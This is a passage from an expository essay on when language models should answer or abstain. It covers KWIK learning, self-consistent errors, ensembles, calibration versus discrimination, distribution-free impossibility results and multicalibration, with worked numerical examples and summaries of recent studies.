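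A model is sometimes right to keep abstaining forever. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* points out that KWIK can treat abstention as temporary because it assumes realizability, under which one label for an input settles what to answer there. But if a smart speaker's small model cannot express the right response to some requests, it should keep passing them to a larger model in the cloud. A language model should also keep abstaining on a question that nobody can answer. KWIK has no unanswerable inputs, because the environment can always provide a label.

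### The bar again, with probabilities

In the bar from the first section, a is the instigator, b is the peacemaker, and the owner has to find this out. Suppose she now gives equal weight to every instigator-peacemaker pair that fits the past evenings. Her confidence in a prediction is the share of those pairs that support it, and she answers whenever that share exceeds 0.6. She sees what happens every evening, even after answering, which is more feedback than a KWIK learner gets.

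On the first evening, a and b are there, and 8 of the 12 pairs predict no fight, so the owner answers "no fight" with confidence 0.67. She is right, and that rules out four pairs. When a and c come in, 5 of the remaining 8 pairs predict no fight, so she answers "no fight" with confidence 0.63, but a fight breaks out. That leaves three pairs. When c comes alone, two of the three predict a fight, so she answers "fight" with confidence 0.67, but the evening is peaceful. She was wrong on two of the three evenings, whereas the enumeration algorithm abstained on all three.

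Her arithmetic is correct, and her probabilities would be perfectly calibrated if someone picked the instigator and peacemaker at random. If the same three evenings were repeated with each of the 12 possible pairs, she would give 36 answers and get 26 right, which matches her average confidence of 26/36. The match also holds at each level of confidence. For example, she is right on 5 of the 8 answers she gives with confidence 5/8, and on 10 of the 15 she gives with confidence 2/3. With the payoffs from the previous section, a threshold of 0.6 means that she gains 0.4 points for a right answer and loses 0.6 for a wrong one. She gains 4.4 points in total over the 12 pairs, so answering is a good policy on average. But her own bar has only one of those pairs, and with that pair she loses 0.8 points over the three evenings.

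With KWIK's feedback, she would never learn anything. At the start, at least 8 of the 12 pairs imply "no fight" for each of the 16 possible groups. She would therefore answer "no fight" on the first evening, receive no label because she had answered, and give the same answer every evening after that. She would be wrong whenever a came without b, as in 4 of the 16 groups.

### KWIK as the limit of infinite error cost

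A threshold of 0.7 would have made her abstain on all three evenings, but it could still let her give a wrong answer in other cases. Suppose a and b come on the first evening, there is no fight, and a comes alone on the second. Of the eight pairs that remain, only (a, b) predicts a fight, so she answers "no fight" with confidence 7/8. If (a, b) is the true pair, a fight breaks out and she is wrong. In this bar, 7/8 is the highest confidence a wrong answer can have. If she answers only above 7/8, she answers only when all remaining pairs agree, and her rule becomes the enumeration algorithm.

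Under the general payoffs, the threshold also approaches 1 as b, the penalty for a wrong answer, grows. A learner that spreads its probability over a hypothesis class can reach a confidence of 1 only if every hypothesis with positive probability gives the same answer. KWIK's ban on errors is therefore the limit of the ordinary decision rule as b goes to infinity.

How large the penalty b must be depends on the class. For the bar, an error needs to cancel only seven correct answers. With singletons on 30-bit strings, where exactly one string is positive, a learner that weighs all hypotheses equally answers "−" to the first string with confidence 1 − 2⁻³⁰. It would abstain only if an error canceled about a billion correct answers. For cut-offs on a line, no finite penalty is enough. For any confidence threshold below 1, the adversary can pick an input close enough to the edge of the gap that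 the learner's confidence exceeds the threshold, then place the true cut-off between that input and the edge.

Raising a language model's confidence threshold towards 1 doesn't make it a KWIK learner, because its score isn't a sum over all the hypotheses that fit the data. If the score is the share of ten sampled answers that agree, a score of 1 means that all ten agreed. If the score is P(True), a score near 1 means that the model puts nearly all its probability on the token "True". A threshold approaching 1 yields a KWIK learner only if the probability is spread over a stated class of hypotheses that contains the truth, and every hypothesis consistent with the data has nonzero weight.

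### The missing hypothesis class

One candidate for a language model's hypothesis class is every function that its network could compute with some setting of its weights. This class is too rich for elimination to be useful. Suppose it can label the N training questions and one new question in every possible way, which requires a VC dimension of at least N + 1. For each possible answer to the new question, the class then contains a function that gives this answer and fits all N training examples. The functions left in the version space disagree, so the learner must abstain. If the same holds for every other new question, elimination can answer only questions from the training data, which the learner could do by memorising them.

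Real networks generalise without eliminating every rival hypothesis. Training picks one setting of the network's weights, and the procedure favours some functions over others that fit the data equally well. This preference is often right. Like the owner's weights on her pairs, it gives a reason to think one consistent hypothesis more likely than another. A KWIK learner may not use such a reason while a rival remains.

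The alternative is a small class, which makes elimination powerful but is unlikely to contain the correct function. Nobody knows how to write a short list of functions from English questions to answers and be sure that the correct one is on it. If it is missing, agreement among the listed functions doesn't guarantee that their answer is right. In the bar example, all twelve pairs wrongly predicted peace when the bar was full, because the patrons included an instigator but no peacemaker.

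Most of a language model's training text also lacks true labels. Some pages repeat a popular myth and others debunk it. No function could agree with all of these pages if they were treated as labels, and a function that predicts well what people write will sometimes predict the myth. Even if the network's class contained the best possible text predictor, realizability would hold only for predicting the text, not for getting the facts right.

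The KWIK protocol also assumes that the target is a function, with one right value for each input. "Name a river in France" has many right answers. Two hypotheses could answer "Loire" and "Rhône" and both be correct, yet a learner that works by elimination would treat this as a disagreement and abstain. One fix is to give the learner a question and a proposed answer, and have it predict whether the answer is acceptable. Each input then has one right value, but the learner still needs a hypothesis class for the new function.

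*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that correct answers to questions with several right answers get higher uncertainty scores than correct answers to questions with only one, so they are harder to tell from errors. When a question is ambiguous, uncertainty can instead look too low, because a model may settle on one reading without mentioning the others and answer consistently.

### Where elimination works on language

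*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a system that answers only when every consistent hypothesis gives the same output. Its task was to translate questions about US geography into database queries. A query consists of predicates, symbols for things such as "area", "city" or "Ohio".

The hypothesis class is a strong simplification of language. Each word always contributes the same collection of predicates, and the output for a whole question is the sum of its words' contributions. The training data do not reveal which word contributed what. But suppose that the system has seen the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It can then work out the predicates for "area of Ohio" as

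(cities in Ohio) − (cities in Iowa) + (area of Iowa).

Everything except "area", "of" and "Ohio" cancels, so the many mappings that fit the three examples all give the same result. The agent in the first section used the same reasoning to work out the cost of a road it had never travelled. In the simplest version of the system, a question is safe to answer exactly when its vector of word counts is a linear combination of the training questions' vectors.

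When the entries of a mapping can be any non-negative real numbers, the consistent mappings form a convex set, and Khani and colleagues prove that the system only has to check two of them. The first lies in the interior of the set. The second is a random point in a small ball around the first, and this ball extends in every direction that the data leave open. If some consistent mappings disagree about a question, the ones that agree with the first mapping form a lower-dimensional slice of the set, like a line across a disc, and the second mapping has probability zero of landing on that slice. So if the two mappings give the same output, then with probability 1 all the consistent mappings do.

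Khani and colleagues compared unanimous prediction with a confidence threshold on artificial data. For the threshold, they fitted a single mapping by least squares and let it answer whenever its predicted counts were close enough to whole numbers. On the training sets least favourable to it, the mapping's precision (the share of given answers that are correct) stayed below 100% at every threshold. Unanimous prediction always had 100% precision, and an unfavourable training set could only reduce its recall (the share of all questions it answered correctly).

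They then tested it on GeoQuery, a set of 880 real questions, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The system recovered the right predicates for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of those, there was only one way to combine them into a complete query, so it produced full queries for 59% of the test questions. It made no errors. The best conventional system of the time had 91.1% precision and recall, so avoiding its errors meant giving up correct answers to about a third of the questions.

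The 100% precision on GeoQuery is an observation and not a guarantee, since Khani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are false for real questions. The system answered about 165 test questions with a full query. If these were random draws, zero errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%, at the 95% confidence level.

Khani and colleagues also had to do a good deal of work to make the assumptions nearly true. "Largest" refers to length in "largest river" and to population in "largest city", so they used pairs of adjacent words instead of single words. They also replaced names with their types, merged two predicates, and discarded training examples that did not fit. Their vocabulary had only 172 words and 57 predicates. A general-purpose chatbot would need a class of this kind for everything people ask about.

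Noise also makes it harder to rule out other answers. If an adversary may have corrupted a limited number of training outputs, the guarantee still holds as long as the mappings contain only whole numbers, although the system can answer fewer questions. With real-valued mappings, the method fails. Once the constraint allows some slack, any mapping strictly inside it can change slightly in any direction and still count as consistent, so there is no input on which all the consistent mappings agree. Language models have real-valued weights and never fit their training text exactly. The result doesn't carry over to them directly, because a slight change to the weights need not change a model's final answer, but it does suggest that fitting the data well enough is a poor basis for ruling answers out.

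### Why samples from one model are not rival hypotheses

Semantic entropy and similar scores also measure agreement, but among answers sampled from one model. These samples all come from the same weights and differ only because the model picks tokens at random. Their agreement shows how strongly those weights favour an answer, not whether other weights that fit the training data would favour a different one. In the bar example, the model is like an owner who has settled on the pair (c, d). She will predict a fight every time c comes alone, and asking her ten times won't make her consider the pair (a, b).

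Suppose that, because of a common misconception, a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95 each time. Ten samples then all agree on that answer about 60% of the time, or about 90% of the time if the probability is 0.99. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of how often the model gives that answer, but no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how far this simple picture holds. They used some runs to estimate a model's preference among the wrong answers to each question, then used those preferences to predict how strongly the samples would agree in other runs where the majority was wrong. For five open-weight models, the preferences accounted for almost all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, they accounted for 81–93% on GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level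 science questions, and 59–78% on AIME mathematics problems. The GPT-4.1 runs came from many people who wrote their own prompts, which may explain the remainder. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement provides graded evidence for an answer but does not certify it.

Those GPT-4.1 runs came from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), in which 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers to each question. On GPQA, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. The participants didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more often, but the two models were equally accurate. Some of the agreement came from a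 bias toward certain positions in the list of options.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. As models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion, these errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Tan and colleagues also measured how well various scores separate errors from correct answers, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, largely because the self-consistent errors were selected for their lack of disagreement. The results for scores that don't use repeated samples are more informative. P(True) fell from 0.67–0.85 on other errors to 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones, and classifiers trained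 on the model's hidden activations fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. So self-consistent errors also look more like correct answers in the model's hidden activations.

Those models date from 2024, but newer ones repeat mistakes too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared each wrong answer from a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model with three extra samples. All three samples supported the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These are too few errors to estimate a rate.

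Reasoning at length before answering seems to make a model's errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. Users are better off overall, but disagreement between samples reveals less about the errors that remain. The probability of the answer's tokens was no safer a guide, since in the 8-billion-parameter model a high value pointed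 to correct answers with reasoning off and to errors with reasoning on.

Changing the prompt is another way to look for disagreement. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks a multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time, and abstains if the model's choice changes. On four small models and four benchmarks, this cut the joint error rate from 40% to 20%. Of the answers that stayed the same, 68.4% were correct, compared with 59.8% of all answers before. Like the check by Khani and colleagues, the procedure compares two outputs and answers only if they match. But their two mappings differ in every respect that the data leave open, whereas a single model may repeat the same misconception under both prompts.

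### Several models instead of one

An ensemble, a group of models that answer the same question, is closer to a version space because its members have different weights. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares how similar a model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to other models' answers. In tests of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, when each model agreed with itself, the models disagreed with one another more on wrong answers than on correct ones. Adding this measure of disagreement to self-agreement made abstention more accurate on a range of tasks with long answers.

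Tan and colleagues found a similar benefit from using a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When they combined the classifier on the first model's activations with one on the activations of a second model, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose to 0.81–0.93.

Other results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This is compatible with the 9.6% because that figure also counts questions that the second model answered correctly or inconsistently. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models shared confident errors more often than expected by chance. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they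 would be expected to pick up some of the same myths.

Even a fully independent ensemble is only a sample of the version space. Suppose that 5% of the consistent hypotheses disagree with the rest about some question. Five hypotheses drawn at random would all agree with the majority about 77% of the time, and the system would answer. A KWIK learner would abstain, since the correct hypothesis may be among the 5%. Khani and colleagues could rely on two mappings because, given the linear structure of their class, those two will almost certainly disagree whenever any mappings in the set do. Nobody has shown a similar property for neural networks.

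Ensembles of large models fall even further from the ideal because training several from scratch is expensive. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) therefore made an ensemble for comparison by fine-tuning only the final layer of one model with 14 random seeds. The members of such an ensemble share all their earlier layers, so they also share any misconception stored there.

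### Lack of knowledge and inherent randomness

A KWIK learner can distinguish its own lack of knowledge from chance. With a fair coin, it abstains until it knows the probability of heads, then answers "0.5", although it still can't predict the next flip. When a language model gives a word a probability of 0.5, the model may lack knowledge, or the outcome may be a matter of chance. Researchers call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain even with full knowledge aleatoric. If they could separate the two in a language model, the model could abstain only when it lacks knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that no framework for measuring uncertainty in such models is widely accepted, and that most existing methods are heuristics for estimating whether an answer is correct.

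*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) varies the question instead of the model. The method generates several clarified versions of a question and has the model answer each one. It counts disagreement between the versions as ambiguity in the question, and the uncertainty that remains within each version as lack of knowledge. For "Who won the championship in 2024?", the clarified versions would name different sports. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that the answers also depend on what the model knows. A model that knows nothing about any of the sports may give scattered answers for that reason alone, so the measure of ambiguity partly reflects ignorance. The 2026 paper proposes measuring the spread of the interpretations directly, without generating answers. This measures ambiguity more cleanly but doesn't show whether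 the model knows the answer under any one interpretation.

Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth, checking whether it was confident about words where a small model was uncertain. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may be uncertain while a large one is confident in "Sweden", so the small model's uncertainty counts as lack of knowledge. After "Vänern is", both are uncertain because many continuations are possible. Simple classifiers on the small model's activations predicted which case applied with an AUROC above 0.9 on text like their training data. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on other kinds of text, such as code, they still scored above 0.8.

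This is good evidence that models contain some information about the source of their uncertainty. But Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, because they count any gap in the large model's knowledge as inherent randomness. The method also considers only words about which the small model is uncertain. If that model is confident of a falsehood, there is no uncertainty to classify, and the method misses the error.

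## Why does calibration on average not protect a single question?

Developers can calibrate any confidence score, however crude, with a set of graded answers. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, developers relabel that score as 0.7. The new score is accurate only as an average over all the questions that share it, so it may be too high or too low for the one question a user asks.

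### What the average covers

Let X be a question together with the model's answer, let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let f(X) be the confidence score. The score is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

Calibration on average groups answers only by their score, not by subject, language or difficulty, so correct answers on one subject can offset errors on another.

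Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with confidence 0.9. Of these, 900 are about common facts and are right, and 100 are about rare drug interactions and are wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated on these answers, because 90% of them are correct. An answering threshold of 0.85 releases all 1,000 answers, including the 100 wrong ones. With the payoffs from the second section (0.15 points for a correct answer and −0.85 for a wrong one), this earns 135 − 85 = 50 points. No other threshold does better, because every threshold releases either all the answers or none. A pharmacist who asks only about these drug interactions gets a wrong answer every time, with a stated confidence of 90%.

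Real models have gaps of this kind between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly on English, such as LLaMA3, are calibrated only in English, and that Aya, a model built to be multilingual, is overconfident in every language tested.

It would be better if f(x) were the probability of a correct answer for each individual x. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with this in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. Once the question and answer are fixed, the answer may simply be right or wrong, so the probability is 1 or 0. Learning such a function would also generally require seeing every possible question.

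### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Suppose a better score gives 1 to the 900 common facts and 0 to the 100 drug interactions. This 0/1 score is also perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.85 it releases the 900 correct answers and none of the errors, which earns 135 points. The constant score of 0.9 lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing, while the 0/1 score has an AUROC of 1.

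A standard formula separates the two properties. The mean squared error of a confidence score, or Brier score, is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = calibration error + E[variance of Y among answers with the same score].

Here the calibration error is the average squared gap between a score and the share of correct answers at that score. It is zero for both scores in the example. The other term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the constant score and 0 for the 0/1 score. Relabelling can remove only the calibration error, because answers that share a score before relabelling still share one afterwards.

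Confidence scores can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still give readers almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who knows only that a model is right 60% of the time can achieve this calibration by printing "60%" next to every answer, an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026).

Yona and colleagues also simulated the effect of weak discrimination, without using a language model. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for correct answers from a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which leans towards 1, and scores for wrong answers from a Beta(1, 1.3) distribution, which leans towards 0. They chose these overlapping distributions to resemble scores that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured on real models in 2025. Yona and colleagues then recalibrated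 the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing map from scores to observed accuracy. This made calibration nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.71.

To cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, the simulated system had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A rough calculation from the two curves gives a similar figure. Withholding four in five wrong answers requires a cut-off of about 0.71 on the original scale, and 0.71^1.8, or 54%, of the correct answers also fall below it.

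The 5% is a joint error rate, meaning the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. The system still answers 48% of the 75% of questions that it could get right, so it answers 36% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. About 12% of the answers it gives are therefore wrong, and this share is the selective risk. By the same curves, lowering the selective risk to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the correct answers. That 97% depends on the extreme upper ends of two invented curves, so real systems could do much better or worse.

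Yona and colleagues put the loss at about 28% of correct answers for an AUROC of 0.85, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They found that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, though several of these come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may have a better trade-off. In the October 2026 figures from the second section, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, compared with 36% and 5% for the simulated system. But the questions are different, and the figures don't show how many correct answers Gemini withholds.

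Yona and colleagues conclude that a model should often hedge instead of abstaining. If 60% of a batch of uncertain answers are right, abstaining on all of them discards the correct ones, whereas a hedge such as "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" keeps them. The confidence each answer expresses should match how consistently the model gives that answer when asked again. This requirement applies to each answer, but it ties the wording to the model's own tendencies rather than to the facts. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help when the model consistently gives a wrong answer.

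### Why no useful procedure covers every input

No useful procedure can keep the error rate below, say, 5% on each individual question without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Vovk (2012) proved this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman had a version of the same result.

The theorem is about procedures, such as conformal methods, that output a set of possible answers. The procedure makes an error if the set omits the correct answer. A set with one member is an ordinary answer, and a set that contains every possible answer amounts to "I don't know".

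Keeping the error rate below some ε on average over all inputs is fairly easy, but the average can hide much higher error rates for some groups. In Vovk's example, a procedure with an advertised error rate of 5% is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

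Vovk considered procedures that output a set of possible answers. He required the set to miss the correct answer with probability at most ε at almost every input, whatever the distribution. He showed that at any input whose own probability is zero, such as an exact measurement on a continuous scale, the set must then include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − ε. If the possible answers are "yes" and "no" and ε is 5%, each is missing at most 5% of the time, so the set contains both at least 90% of the time. A set containing both is in effect an abstention, and the procedure abstains this often however easy the question is and however much data it has.

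A finite sample can't rule out a small region where the procedure fails. Suppose a developer has 10,000 graded yes/no questions, drawn at random from those that users ask. Let x be a question that accounts for one in 10 million user questions. Compare two worlds that differ only in the correct answer to x, which is "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

1. The chance that x is among the 10,000 graded questions is at most 10,000/10,000,000, or 0.1%.
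2. Unless x is among them, the data look exactly the same in both worlds, so the procedure behaves the same way in both.
3. In the "no" world, the procedure must include "no" in its set for x at least 95% of the time, because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution.
4. Therefore, it must also include "no" at least 94.9% of the time in the "yes" world, where "no" is wrong.

In the "yes" world, it must also include "yes" at least 95% of the time, so its set contains both answers at least 89.9% of the time. Vovk shrinks the region where the two worlds differ until the 0.1% allowance disappears.

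The theorem excludes inputs that recur. If x appears many times in the graded data, the procedure can use those cases alone to control the error rate for x. It can't do this for a question worded for the first time, because the graded data contains no earlier cases of it.

We could also assume that one of the two worlds is impossible. Statisticians often assume smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar outcomes. This assumption is risky for language. "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" differ by one word, but the first combination is usually safe, while the second can cause serious bleeding.

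A KWIK learner relies on realizability instead. In the bar from the first section, any two instigator-peacemaker pairs make different predictions for at least four of the sixteen possible groups of patrons. The learner can therefore ignore a world that differs from the true one for a single group, because that world is outside the hypothesis class. The class of singletons gives much less protection, because any two of its hypotheses differ on only two strings.

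Barber and colleagues looked for a weaker guarantee that might still be achievable: an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs, without specifying in advance which groups matter. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate to αδ, which is 0.5% for α = 5% and δ = 10%. Even if all the errors then fall within one group that makes up 10% of the inputs, the error rate in that group is only 0.5%/10% = 5%. But a procedure with an overall error rate of 0.5% has to output very large sets, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no procedure does better. This is because "every group" includes groups made up of exactly those inputs on which the procedure fails. In the example of 1,000 answers, the 100 about drug interactions are such a group, with exactly 10% of the questions.

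A guarantee is easier to achieve if it covers only groups from a restricted collection. How much easier depends on the collection's VC dimension, with each group treated as a hypothesis that labels its members 1 and all other inputs 0. Barber and colleagues show that if the groups can split almost any 2n + 2 inputs in every possible way, where n is the number of data points, the crude method is again about as good as any. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log²n, much smaller sets are possible. Later work also considers weaker guarantees. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) restates the impossibility result and proposes a relaxed target, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists validity within each stated group among the partial ways around it.

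### Calibration within stated groups

The corresponding idea for confidence scores is multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, to prevent algorithms that predict loan repayment or illness from neglecting parts of the population. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group g in a stated collection:

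P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in g) = p for every p and every g.

Groups can overlap, so a question about a child's dose of a medicine can belong to both "medicine" and "arithmetic". This is why developers can't just calibrate each group separately, since the correction for one group might spoil another. Instead, they use a loop. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

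1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, compute the bias, which is the share of correct answers minus the score.
3. Pick the combination for which the bias squared, multiplied by the combination's share of all answers, is largest.
4. Add the bias to the score of every answer in that combination, and round again.
5. Repeat until the calibration error of each group, multiplied by the group's share of all answers, is at most a chosen tolerance α.

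The same 1,000 answers with confidence 0.9 can be split into two groups, "common facts" and "drug interactions". The bias is +0.1 for the facts and −0.9 for the drug interactions. Weighted by group size, the squared biases are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the facts and 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 for the drug interactions, so the loop starts with the drug interactions and lowers their score to 0. In the next round, it raises the score of the facts to 1. The result is the 0/1 score from earlier, and a threshold of 0.85 no longer releases any errors. Ordinary relabelling can't separate answers that share a score, but the loop can because it also uses the group.

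The loop always stops because each correction lowers the mean squared error by a minimum amount that depends on α, and that error can't fall below zero. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds, or 400 for a tolerance α of 0.1. Since each correction lowers the error, protecting groups need not make the score less accurate overall.

A bank can group customers by age or address, but prompts to a chatbot come without such labels. Detommaso and colleagues create groups in two ways. They cluster prompts with similar numerical representations, and they ask a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics.

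### How much it helps language models

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared when the model wrote the biography again, and formed 77 overlapping groups from personal attributes such as sex. The table gives Llama's calibration errors on test data, converted from mean squares to typical gaps in percentage points.

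| Adjustment to the score | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 65 |
| Platt scaling (one curve for all claims) | 1.5 | 24 |
| Correction loop | 1.9 | 12 |
| Platt scaling with a term for each group | 1.2 | 8 |

After ordinary Platt scaling, the score looked almost perfectly calibrated overall but was off by 24 points in one group. Using the groups in the calibration reduced that gap by half or two thirds and made the overall figure little or no worse. The remaining gap, 8 points at best, is still enough to put many answers on the wrong side of a threshold.

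Detommaso and colleagues tested four models on exam questions and got more mixed results. For medicine, the typical gap was 25 points before adjustment. Ordinary histogram binning, which shifts all answers with the same score by the same amount, reduced it to 23, and an improved version of the loop reduced it to 8. But a two-parameter rescaling that ignored the groups also reduced it to 8. Across all subjects, the mean squared error was 0.225 with the improved loop and 0.228 with the rescaling, so the groups added little to the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

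Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, likewise found that models that are well calibrated to begin with tend to be fairly well multicalibrated too. Their study covered many kinds of data, but its largest language models had only 90 million parameters. One difficulty is that graded answers set aside for the loop can't also be used to train the model. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark results in which ordinary calibration methods, such as isotonic regression, produced better multicalibration than splitting the data between training and the loop.

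More recently, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 open models on three programming tasks and found that an ensemble of local calibrators could improve on a single global one. This approach addresses the same problem as multicalibration, though it is a different method. For one of the tasks, refining existing code, the score was not adequately calibrated without local calibrators.

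### Missing groups, small groups and single questions

Multicalibration gives no guarantee for a group that nobody listed. Suppose the developers of the example system list "medicine" but not "drug interactions", and that medicine includes 300 of the common facts as well as the 100 drug interactions. The loop then gives all 400 medical answers a score of 0.75 and the other 600 a score of 1, and these scores are perfectly multicalibrated for that list. With a threshold of 0.85, the system withholds 300 correct medical answers to stop 100 errors, while with a threshold of 0.7 it releases all 100 errors.

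Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow very large collections of groups, such as all those that some combination of four attributes can define. But they note that protecting every possible subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample of graded cases can't provide.

Group size is a bigger obstacle than the number of groups. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest bound, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 1,000 groups to 2,000 requires only about 10% more. But halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound by 64. They improve on this bound, but small groups still require a lot of data. By the coin formula from the first section, 738 graded answers are enough to estimate an accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If a group accounts for one question in 1,000, getting 738 answers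 from it by random sampling takes about 738,000 graded questions, and the loop then has to divide those 738 by score. Developers can collect questions from a rare group deliberately, but only if they already know that the group matters.

The loop can even make the score worse when it has too few examples. If all ten graded answers in a small group happen to be correct, it raises their score to 1, although the true accuracy could easily be 75%. Detommaso and colleagues found that the basic loop overfit in this way. Their improved version works with larger sets of answers and stops when the error on separate validation data no longer falls. This makes the corrections more reliable but leaves the smallest groups uncorrected. The guarantee also covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as the graded ones, and Detommaso and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial prompts.

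Shrinking the groups until each contains a single question doesn't solve the problem either. If the answer to that question is simply right or wrong, the only calibrated score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so choosing the score requires knowing whether the answer is correct. Someone could grade the answer, but then the user wouldn't need the score. Without a grade, the data are consistent with the answer being right or wrong.

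## What happens when the questions differ from those used for calibration?

Calibration describes an average over the questions that developers graded. An answering threshold fitted to those questions can stop working if users ask different questions or if the right answers to the same questions change.

### Changed questions and changed answers

Sort the questions into kinds, and let kind k make up a share w_k of them. The system answers a fraction c_k of the questions of that kind, and a fraction r_k of those answers are wrong. Selective risk is then

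R = Σ w_k c_k r_k / Σ w_k c_k.

When users ask different questions, the shares w_k change. The example system from the previous section gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and is right about all common facts and wrong about all rare drug interactions. When 10% of questions are about drug interactions, its selective risk is 10%. If a hospital adopts the system and half the questions are about drug interactions, the selective risk rises to 50%, even though the system's answer and confidence for any given question are unchanged. With the payoffs for τ = 0.85, the result per hundred questions falls from +5 points to −35. If users ask a kind of question that was missing from the graded set, the developers have no estimate of r_k for that kind.

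When the true answers change, the error rates r_k change instead. If a ninth of the common facts go out of date, the original system's selective risk doubles to 20%, even though users ask the same questions as before.

Changing the questions can't make a KWIK learner err, because its guarantee covers any sequence of inputs, but it can make the learner abstain more for a while. In the bar from the first section, the learner has three instigator-peacemaker pairs left after two evenings and can predict the outcome for nine of the sixteen possible groups. If only the other seven groups come from then on, the learner abstains at most twice more, since each label removes at least one pair. The guarantee still depends on a known hypothesis class. A later section describes other methods that tolerate arbitrary test questions, and they depend on one too.

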